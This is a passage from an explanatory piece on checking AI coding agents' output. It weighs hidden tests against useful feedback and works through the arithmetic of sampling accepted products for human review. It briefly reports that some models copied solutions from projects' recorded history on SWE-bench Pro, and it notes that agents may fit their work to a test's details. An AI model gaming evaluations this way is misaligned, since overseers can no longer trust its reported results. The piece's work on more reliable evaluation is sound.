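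**Hiding the test** prevents agents from fitting their work to its details, but it makes feedback less useful, because an agent that learns only that a hidden scenario failed may not know what to repair. Hiding the test files alone is also not enough. SWE-bench never shows its tests to the agent, but they are public, so they can end up in a model's training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources.

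**Sampling for human review** is the only one of the three methods that measures errors on the agents' real work and can reveal a kind of fault nobody thought to plant. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated runs. If people review 59 accepted products chosen at random and find nothing wrong, the team can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of accepted products are right. If the reviewers notice only four faults in five, that share drops to about 94%.

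Reviewing 59 accepted products takes about 30 hours at half an hour each. A team that reviews ten a week needs six weeks, and it has to restart the count if it changes the model, the agents' instructions or the test during that time. The team should also review some rejected products, because reviewing only accepted ones can't reveal wrongful rejections.
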